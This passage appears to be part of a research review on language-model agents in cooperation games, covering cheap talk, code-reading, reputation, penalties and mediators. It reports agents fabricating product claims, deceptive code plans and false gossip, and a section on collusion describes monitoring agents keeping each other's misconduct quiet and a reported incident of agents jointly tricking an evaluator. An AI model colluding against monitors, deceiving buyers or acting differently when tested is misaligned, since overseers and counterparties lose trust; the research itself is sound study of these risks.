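Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents kept choosing the same option, not whether their messages were true. Much of the average improvement came from Qwen and Granite, which behaved strangely without messages. About 92% of Qwen's agents and 83% of Granite's changed their choice after every round. With messages, switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, but only 14.5 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

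Qwen alternated even in Harmony, where a player does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. Messages raised Qwen's average payoff there from 2.37 to 4.68. Since a player in Harmony doesn't need to trust its partner's promises, the messages must have helped Qwen in some way other than by making promises believable.

A further test supports this explanation. Lorè and colleagues took decisions from completed games and changed only the latest message. Compared with no message, the partner's actual message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, while four irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the irrelevant text reduced switching as much as the real message did. The content of the partner's message did affect Qwen, because the same irrelevant sentences made its choices less stable when they appeared to come from the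 partner. But some of the benefit came from having more text in the prompt.

### Cooperative and selfish partners

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) instructed each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew which the other was. They ran 26,880 games of the same four types, using GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the version, the agents exchanged ordinary sentences, exchanged numbers or stayed silent.

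When two cooperative agents played a single round after exchanging sentences, they cooperated at least 98% of the time in every game and with every model. When one of the two agents was selfish, the pair's average cooperation fell to between 27% and 51% in every game except Harmony.

This fall is partly expected, because the average is 50% if the cooperative agent always cooperates and the selfish one never does. Results near 50% may therefore mean only that both agents followed their instructions. A result of 27% means that the cooperative agent must often have given up cooperating too. If its selfish partner never cooperated, the cooperative agent did so only about 54% of the time.

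Compared with silence, talk sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it. When two selfish GPT-4o agents played a single Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging sentences raised cooperation from zero to 14%. When a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent played the stag hunt, it lowered cooperation from 52% to 35%. Two selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 33% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they exchanged sentences, and 74% across all the other versions.

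Lower cooperation can be a sensible response to what the other agent says. In one exchange that Buscemi and colleagues reproduce, a selfish GPT-4o agent argued that both players should defect, and then defected. Agents were instructed to stay in character, and the conversation revealed this one's selfishness only because it did not try to look cooperative. A deceiver would have promised to cooperate, so the experiment shows how cooperative agents fare with selfish partners but is weaker evidence about how they would fare with deceivers.

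### Overlapping interests and trained habits

These results conflict with the theory of cheap talk less than they seem to. Under the theory, talk can help when the players' interests overlap, as they do completely in Harmony and largely in the stag hunt. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping a promise can be in an agent's interest if the agents play repeatedly and do not know which round is the last, as in the games that Lorè and colleagues studied.

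A single Prisoner's Dilemma offers no such reward. In the study by Buscemi and colleagues, pairs instructed to be cooperative still cooperated almost every time, but talk may have added little to the effect of those instructions. Such pairs running on Mistral Large cooperated at least 85% of the time in this game even when they could not communicate. These agents resemble the people who, as Farrell and Rabin observed, tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

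Some of the behaviour looks more like habit than strategy. Some agents alternated in Harmony, and selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated in most of their single Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent that cared only about its payoff would do neither. Meaningless messages can also disrupt a cooperative habit. When Buscemi and colleagues replaced the messages with random numbers, cooperation between cooperative Mistral Large agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from an average of 95% to 59%.

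A model's habit of honesty can still be useful to a buyer that knows which model it is dealing with and what instructions that model has received. In KnownLieBench, MiniMax-M2.7 lied in 3% to 5% of cases when it had only a business goal, and in more than 80% when instructed to lie. Thirteen of the 18 models lied in more than 80% of cases under those instructions. A dishonest operator can write such instructions or choose a model that lies readily, and the buyer can't tell from the seller's messages alone which model or instructions produced them.

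## Experiments in which agents see each other's code, wholly or in part

A buyer that can read a seller's program doesn't have to rely only on the seller's messages. In theory, programs that read each other's code can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes an early attempt to put this into practice, a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Automatic analysis of the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are much better at reading code, and researchers have begun to test whether agents built on them can use what they read.

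### Predicting what a program will do

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. Its benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs that people wrote to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 make some choices at random. The model has to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers found the right answers by running the programs.

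Programmers tend to name things after what they do, so a model could sometimes guess the answer from a name. To prevent this, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner made a second version of each program without comments or meaningful class names, and a third in which every name was a random string. Some models answered at once, and others reasoned step by step first:

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
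|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1, at once | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models did almost as well without the names, which suggests that they followed the logic of the code. Step-by-step reasoning mattered much more than the names. Without it, Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The strategies come from a public library, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

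An accuracy of 88% would be enough to make cooperation the better strategy in a simple case. Suppose an agent playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma has a language model read the other program, then cooperates if the model predicts cooperation and defects otherwise. If the model is right 88% of the time about both cooperators and defectors, a program that always cooperates scores 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 on average, and one that always defects scores 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. But a deceiver that could disguise its code well enough to fool the model more than 41% of the time would score higher than the cooperator.

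SPARC does not measure how often a deceiver could do that, because nobody wrote these strategies to mislead a reader. The question is also narrow, because a program that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh counts as cooperative, even though a buyer has most reason to fear this kind of patient deceiver.

### Agents that write programs for each other to read

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language-model agents write the programs. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, an open model, and differed only in their instructions. Selfish agents had to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents had to do the same without deceiving or harming the opponent, although they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever this helped, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

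Two agents played ten matches of ten rounds each. Before each match, each agent studied its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program. During the match, each program received the text of the opponent's current program. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. A model can reproduce well-known Prisoner's Dilemma strategies from its training, but in the Coin Game the agents have to work out their own.

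Every kind of agent generally did best when its opponent was cooperative. Selfish and deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of cooperative ones, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, despite their instructions. The selfish agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, while the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on which agents were paired.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified what each new program was trying to do. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit a weakness, and were the only ones to write misleading code with any frequency. But GPT-4o could see each agent's private plan as well as its code, so its labels do not show that an opponent could have spotted the deception.

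In one match of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always moved towards a predictable coin. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own. It also planned to hide this with a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and with comments that described the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. But the finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comments, and the loop that predicted the opponent's moves was in plain view.

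### Reading less as play goes on

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tracked how much each program's choices depended on the text of the opponent's code. This dependence was greatest in the first match and then dropped sharply. The programs became simpler over time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as agents settled on variants of tit for tat, but mostly became more complicated in the Coin Game.

The agents still studied their opponents, but they did so between matches and relied less on their programs to read the opponent's code. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the new programs in the later matches as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

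Seeing only an opponent's previous program gives an agent weaker protection than program equilibrium does. DupocBot examines the program it is facing now and cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. An agent that prepares for the opponent's previous program can lose to a new one. The loss is small in a ten-round match, because a program that responds to moves can retaliate one round after a betrayal, but a single large deal has no later round in which to retaliate.

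The repeated rounds also make it hard to tell how much the visible code contributed. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation without access to code, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no comparison games in which the code was hidden.

### Which agents survive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model how a mixed population would evolve. In this model, called replicator dynamics, agents meet at random, and a type becomes more common if it earns more than the population average.

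In the Coin Game, selfish agents eliminated both cooperative and deceptive agents, whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so whichever type is common enough at the start can keep the other out. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is effective and easy to write, whereas good play in the Coin Game is harder to program.

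"Deceptive" here describes the agents' instructions, and their programs may still have cooperated much of the time. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on competition to remove deceivers, even when all agents can read each other's code.

The study covers two games with two players each. The agents always saw each other's real programs, so none could show one program and run another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof of what a program will do, and they leave open whether code written by language models could pass such a check. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are probably better both at reading code and at writing misleading code, and the study doesn't show which ability improves faster.

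### A language model in place of a proof

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents could read each other because they wrote short programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder for agents controlled directly by neural networks. A network that took another network's weights as input would have to be large enough to process all of them, so two networks that had to read each other would both have to keep growing. Weights also describe behaviour poorly, since networks with very different weights can act alike.

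Lin and colleagues therefore express each agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions, as source code, and use a language model as an approximate interpreter. The model updates the agents' programs in turn. It reads one agent's code, which stays fixed, and writes a program for the other agent that should do well against that code. The system runs the new program, and the model revises it using any error messages and the score.

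This avoids having to prove anything about the code, but a language model can misread it. The setup also differs from program equilibrium in that the finished programs do not read their opponents' code, because the language model has already read it. If one agent changed its code afterwards, the other's program would not detect the change.

The tests used o4-mini. In three simple games, two agents had to choose matching options, and both always received the same payoff. In one, each got 11 if both chose the first option, but each lost 30 if one chose the first and the other the second. The agents quickly found the best outcome in all three games. They were less reliable in a game where two agents move around a grid and have to pick up food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average score fluctuated and fell in the later stages.

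These games were fully cooperative, so neither agent had anything to gain by misleading the other. Lin and colleagues give this as one reason for sharing the code. Their results are evidence that language models can adapt to code they read, but not that the models can judge a stranger's honesty from it.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* uses strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide something with another player who has no say. Here, everyone can see each player's strategy, and a language model interprets it to decide what the player does. An agent could state in a sentence that it shares with those who share, but what it does would depend on how the model interprets that sentence.

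### What agents can do with partial information

Agents that meet in a market will seldom see each other's full code. They may know only which company's model the other uses, or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues, whose computer-checked proofs about DupocBot appeared earlier, also modeled this partial transparency. Each program receives a belief about the other instead of the other's code. The belief lists the programs the other might be, with a probability for each, and depends on which program the other really is.

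If the belief always assigns 100% probability to the right program, the players see each other's programs in full, and the model gives the same results as program equilibrium. If the belief is the same whatever program the other player submits, the players learn nothing about each other's programs, and the model reduces to the ordinary game.

For the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues adapted programs such as DupocBot. For each program on the list, the adapted DupocBot tries to prove that it would cooperate if it were certain to be facing that program. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least a set level, called the caution level.

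A small case shows how this works. Suppose there are only two programs, the adapted DupocBot and one that always defects. Each player's belief puts a probability *x* on the program it is really facing and the rest on the other one. The adapted DupocBot then behaves as follows:

| Probability on the right program (*x*) | Caution level | Against its copy | Against the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | Cooperates | Defects |
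| 70% | 80% | Defects | Defects |
| 70% | 20% | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In the top row, two copies earn 3 each, and a player that switched to the defector would earn 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium. In the middle row, the program is too cautious given what it can see, so two copies earn only 1 each. In the bottom row, it is too trusting, so a player that switched to the defector would earn 5.

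Cooperation is therefore stable only if the caution level is at most *x* and more than 1 − *x*. When *x* is 50%, which means the players learn nothing, no caution level meets both conditions. When *x* is 100%, every level above zero does.

Mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if players can also choose a third program that always defects but gives the other player the same belief as the adapted DupocBot does. Even if *x* is 99%, the adapted DupocBot will cooperate with this lookalike. The lookalike then earns 5, so either player would gain by switching to it.

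Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this. If each player can always make its program act differently without changing what the other player sees, the players can reach only the outcomes that are equilibria of the ordinary game (the theorem covers equilibria in which players do not choose their programs at random). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. So even a large amount of information about an agent can't support cooperation if none of it would change when the agent decided to cheat.

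Testing is one example, because an agent that can tell tests from real jobs can behave differently on the real jobs without the buyer noticing.

### More transparency, more cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas with eight programs, including unconditional cooperators and defectors, programs that simulate their opponent, and DupocBot. Each program scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 and the defector gained 3.

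The experiment with full transparency started from 1,000 randomly drawn populations and let the more successful programs spread. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside unconditional cooperators and a program that copies how its opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator. The unconditional cooperators could not have survived alone, because defectors would have exploited them.

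The researchers also added two hostile programs. Each cooperates with every program except one particular proof-based program, which for one of them is DupocBot. With both present, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation.

The level of partial transparency is the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a level of 0.5 gives as much information as one and a half questions. The experiments used two kinds of information. One makes programs look alike if they act alike against most opponents, and the other makes them look alike if their source code is similar.

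At each caution level, full cooperation became possible once transparency reached a certain threshold:

| Caution level | Threshold when programs that act alike look alike | Threshold when programs with similar code look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population evolved full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both players cooperated in about a fifth of encounters. More cautious programs needed more information, and those that required certainty needed full transparency.

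These thresholds depend partly on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer for the table. Under the other, full cooperation still evolved at high transparency, but it was also possible in some separate ranges at lower transparency, so there was no single threshold.

The simulations contain no language models, and their programs come from a short list that everyone knows. A real deceiver could write a program that is not on the list. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always helps in other games. Their theorem also implies that a lookalike could defeat signals that remove nearly all of the uncertainty, so the amount of information is a poor guide unless one knows what the information is about.

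### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents may be able to cooperate knowing only a single number that measures how different their policies are from each other. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied such agents in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might see that they were built from the same code.

In the paper's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

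If both players choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. Its agent cooperates 80% of the time, because the threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. The other agent also sees the larger difference and cooperates only 90% of the time. The player that lowered its threshold gains 0.2 from defecting more and loses 0.3 from the other agent's defections, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

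Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single number measuring how much two agents differ can support the same outcomes as full access to code, including the lopsided agreements, if the measure is chosen suitably. But a natural measure rules out many of those outcomes. In symmetric games where each player's action changes the payoffs by a fixed amount, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, provided that exact copies look the most similar and some technical conditions hold. Agents that cooperate because they are alike therefore have fewer possible bargains to choose among than agents that read each other's code.

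The researchers also trained neural networks to play a complicated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. In all 26 runs where two networks simply learned to do well against each other, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks, which taught it to cooperate only with similar opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. They settled into partial cooperation in 26 of the 28 runs, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77.

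Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried a version of this with language models. They told pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents, which could not coordinate with each other, to write programs that would cooperate with similar code. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Once both had cooperated in a round, they continued to cooperate in 305 of 306 cases.

However, both agents had the same instructions, which suggested starting with cooperation and using strategies such as tit for tat when in doubt. The instructions also suggested counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the other program, a test that is as easy to fool as the text searches in the early tournaments.

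Similarity doesn't establish honesty, because two deceivers may be very similar, and an honest agent with an unusual design may look different from every other honest agent. A measure of similarity also has to capture the differences that matter. An instruction to cheat on contracts above $1,000 adds one sentence to an agent's text, so an agent with the instruction would look nearly identical to one without it if the measure compared texts. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that their own networks may cooperate with opponents that are too different from them. The networks had learned to tell copies from random networks, which is easier than recognising an opponent that has been trained to be uncooperative.

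### The risk of collusion

Cooperation between agents can harm others, and Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with such cases. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on agents checking each other. In a debate, for example, each agent points out flaws in the other's argument. In some forms of oversight, one model watches another for misconduct.

Suppose two agents monitor each other, and the owner rewards each for reporting the other. If both would rather go unreported than collect the reward, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. DupocBot would work as well for them as for honest traders, because its decision doesn't depend on whether anyone else is harmed.

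Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The researchers present this as a puzzle that their theory might help explain, not as evidence that the agents had read each other's code.

They conclude that people who design such safeguards should control how much agents can learn about each other. In their simulations, honest agents need the same level of transparency to cooperate as dishonest agents need to collude. With a caution level of 80% and information about behaviour, that level is 0.48. Someone running a market would want transparency above that level, while an owner whose agents monitor each other would want it below.

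The two aims conflict less if the people in charge can see more than the agents can. An owner could inspect both agents fully and still hide from each which model the other runs on. But agents may reveal their model through how they write or act, and the simulations suggest that even a little of this information can be enough for cooperation to evolve. At a caution level of 50%, when programs with similar code looked alike, full cooperation evolved at a transparency of 0.07, which is about a fifth of the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question.

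## Experiments with reputation, mediators and contracts

A buyer that can't judge a seller by its words or its code can still ask how the seller treated earlier buyers. Reputation requires no deposit and no proof about the seller's software. It deters cheating because a seller that cheats loses future business. The strength of this deterrent depends on how much that business is worth and whether the seller can escape its record.

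### How much a reputation can deter

In the $100 market, an honest seller earns $30 on each sale. A deceiver earns $100 once, and then no buyer deals with it again. Suppose there is one sale per round, and the seller values each round's income at δ times the previous round's, because later money is worth less to it or because the market may close first. Honest trade is then worth 30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30/(1 − δ) dollars, which is at least $100 if δ is 0.7 or more. A seller that sees only a 60% chance of another round values honest trade at $75, so it does better by cheating.

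This assumes that buyers hear about every cheat. If they hear about only a share *q* of them, a seller can cheat every time and earn $100 each time until buyers hear about one. Honesty then pays only if *q* is at least 7(1 − δ)/(3δ). When δ is 0.7, buyers have to hear about every cheat, but when δ is 0.9, about 26% is enough.

A deceiver that can return under a new name escapes punishment. If buyers trust the new name at once, the deceiver can cheat in every round and earn $100 each time instead of $30. Each time it cheats, it gains $70 but uses up a name, so a name must cost at least $70 to make honesty the better choice (about $78 if the seller buys its next name a round later and δ is 0.9). The market could charge this as a registration fee, or buyers could pay newcomers only $30 for their first sale. Honest newcomers would bear the same cost and need three sales to come out ahead. A returnable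 bond would cost them less.

### Sellers that invent product features

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* also reports an experiment in a simulated online market, where language-model agents write product listings. The researchers built the market from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each agent sees some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, and can add its own claims. The fabrication rate is the share of these added claims that the product's full catalogue entry does not support.

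The agents' instructions told them to list only features that their product had. When also instructed to match or beat their rivals, they still fabricated 63% to 80% of the claims they added. The four models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. One version of the competitive instruction also told agents to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could take as permission to ignore the request for honesty, but fabrication was high under the other version too.

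The researchers tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty helped much. When agents were under pressure to win, the warning reduced fabrication to 43% for Gemini and 48% for GPT-4.1 mini, but Llama stayed at 72% and Gemma at 81%.

Buyers also favored listings with fabricated claims. Four language models acting as buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with invented features added, and each preferred the one with invented features at least 80% of the time. They could not check the claims, so choosing the listing with more features was reasonable.

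### A penalty based on complaints

The platform in this market never learns which claims are false. It sees only how many buyers complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, and sells less when its reputation is lower. In every round, the reputation recovers part of the way towards 1, and then the platform subtracts a penalty. The researchers call their penalty rule CARP, for "Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty":

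penalty = *c* × (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

- *D* is the seller's complaint rate in that round.
- τ is the complaint rate that the platform tolerates, about 7.5% in the experiment. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, an honest seller stays below τ. The "max" then makes its penalty zero.
- 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. The researchers assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6, each excess complaint costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero.
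- *c* sets the overall severity.

For example, at a complaint rate of 17.5% (10 percentage points above the tolerance), a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c* and a seller with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28*c*.

The platform can estimate τ from the complaint rates of its least criticised sellers if enough sellers are nearly honest. It can't estimate λ this way, because it never sees which buyers were misled. The researchers had to assume how quickly complaints decline as trust grows.

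In markets of 30 sellers over five rounds, CARP had the best score of the seven policies tested, for all four models. The score combined the share of buyers who were misled with the sales that honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, but only 89% to 96% under the five other penalty rules.

A seller can still mislead some buyers without exceeding the tolerance. If 30% of misled buyers complain and 5% of satisfied ones do, a seller can mislead a tenth of its buyers before complaints reach 7.5%. When the researchers explained the tolerance to the language-model agents and told them to stay just under it, the agents overshot, fabricating 47% to 77% of their added claims and losing reputation. A seller that calculated perfectly would harm buyers less than these agents did but would never be penalized. If misled buyers complain hardly more often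 than satisfied ones, the rule stops working.

### Did the penalty make the agents honest?

CARP can protect buyers by taking sales away from liars, even if the liars never change. The researchers also wanted the agents to stop lying, so they added a reflection step called SPARC (unrelated to the code-reading benchmark of the same name). After any round in which a seller's reputation falls, software adds a note to the seller's prompt. The note says that the seller's reputation and sales fell, attributes this to whatever the seller last changed in its listing, and instructs it to reverse that change. The note doesn't mention honesty. A second version stays in the prompt for the rest of the run and instructs the seller not to reintroduce the change.

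For comparison, some agents could lie without penalty because their reputation never fell. Some received a neutral note of the same length, at the same times, about the organisation and wording of their listings. Without a penalty, the neutral note changed the fabrication rate by at most 4 percentage points, and adding the CARP penalty made almost no further difference. Only the penalty and the SPARC note together had a large effect. With the lasting version of the SPARC note, fabrication was 57 and 62 points lower for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, than among agents that could lie without penalty. With the temporary version, agents resumed lying once their reputation recovered.

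The researchers interpret this as self-interest rather than obedience, since agents lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales. But the note also includes instructions on what to do, and in the main comparison, agents that faced no penalty never received it. The researchers mention that when a version of the note appeared every round, agents were honest even without a penalty. When the prompt instead included an explanation every round of how false claims reduce reputation and sales, but no instruction to reverse anything, fabrication under the penalty stayed near 50%. So the agents seem to have responded at least partly to being told what to change.

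SPARC also runs on the seller's side, so a deceiver's operator could leave it out. Buyers would then have only the penalty to protect them.

### Agents that gossip

Without a central platform, agents have to learn about each other from experience and from what others tell them. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system that lets agents do this. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and of itself, with a score from −1 to 1. It can pass its opinion of the partner to a third agent, and it decides whether to deal with the partner again.

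The researchers tested RepuNet on 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, some selfish by instruction and some cooperative. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme, and made investments in which the partner could break an agreement about sharing the proceeds. These are the cooperation rates in the last five rounds:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
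|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ten agents had selfish instructions and ten had altruistic ones. A cooperation rate of 93% means that even the selfish agents cooperated at least 86% of the time. The 9% rate without reputations means that even the altruistic agents mostly defected, cooperating at most 18% of the time.

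Gossip added little to what agents learned for themselves. The researchers analysed the tone of gossip in the energy-saving scenario and found that about 90% of it was positive, so it would have given little warning of a cheat. In RepuNet, listeners rate how credible each piece of gossip is, but the reported experiments did not include agents planted to spread lies.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested false gossip. In their main game, one agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. The same two agents never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. Instead, it publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every later partner can read this message. Each agent is instructed to care only about its own total payoff.

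The researchers proved that self-interested agents can sustain giving if the game has no known end, messages are public, and each round counts for at least *c*/*b* as much as the one before, where *c* is the cost of a gift and *b* its benefit. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 2, that threshold is one half. Perfectly rational agents cannot sustain giving without public information, or if they know which round is the last. They have no reason to give in a known last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first, as in the sale split into ten parts.

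Language-model agents roughly followed this pattern. In games with no known end, they gave this often:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

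When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the first four in the table) mostly refused to give, even with gossip. Some of the other models kept giving.

To test false gossip, the researchers added two attackers that never gave anything, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. These regular agents compared the messages with their own experience, discounted the false accusations and gave less to the attackers. In another version, donors could publish false reports about themselves. The strongest reasoning models remained mostly generous and truthful, while some weaker ones refused to give, claimed they had given, and earned less.

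These attackers were fairly easy to expose, because everyone who met them as a recipient had first-hand evidence against them. A deceiver that usually gave, and cheated only on large gifts, would leave less evidence. An operator with many Sybil identities could also outnumber the honest witnesses, as manipulated ratings in real agent registries illustrate. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the wording of gossip with a bare 0 or 1 and didn't tell agents what the numbers meant, cooperation dropped sharply.

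Agents can also learn to gossip for their own benefit. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that learned from its own reward alone when to give and how to rate others. Its ratings benefited it by influencing how others behaved, so a truthful rating from such an agent is also a strategic choice.

### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared reputation with three other ways to support cooperation. It used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted every agent to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

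The agents played four games, each of which tempts players away from the outcome that is best for the group:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty. Each therefore wants to go just below the other, which drives rational players down to $2.
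- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they don't, but a player who keeps the returns gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits all of them. Each gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but each does better by leaving the contributions to others.

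Without any mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents change partners after every round and see the new partner's recent record. A longer version of the record also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, so an agent can tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment.

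A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. A player that delegates then never does worse than one that decides for itself. If the other player has delegated, delegating earns 2 and defecting alone earns 1. If the other player has not delegated, the mediator defects, which is the best reply.

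A contract changes the payoffs by requiring one player to give points to another. If both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points, a lone defector keeps 1 of its 3 points and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Each player then gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

Each agent proposed a plan or contract, all of them voted, and the most widely approved proposal took effect. If it was a contract, the agents then also had to sign it.

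The table below shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. A score of 0% means they earned no more than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The figures for single games come from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
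|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
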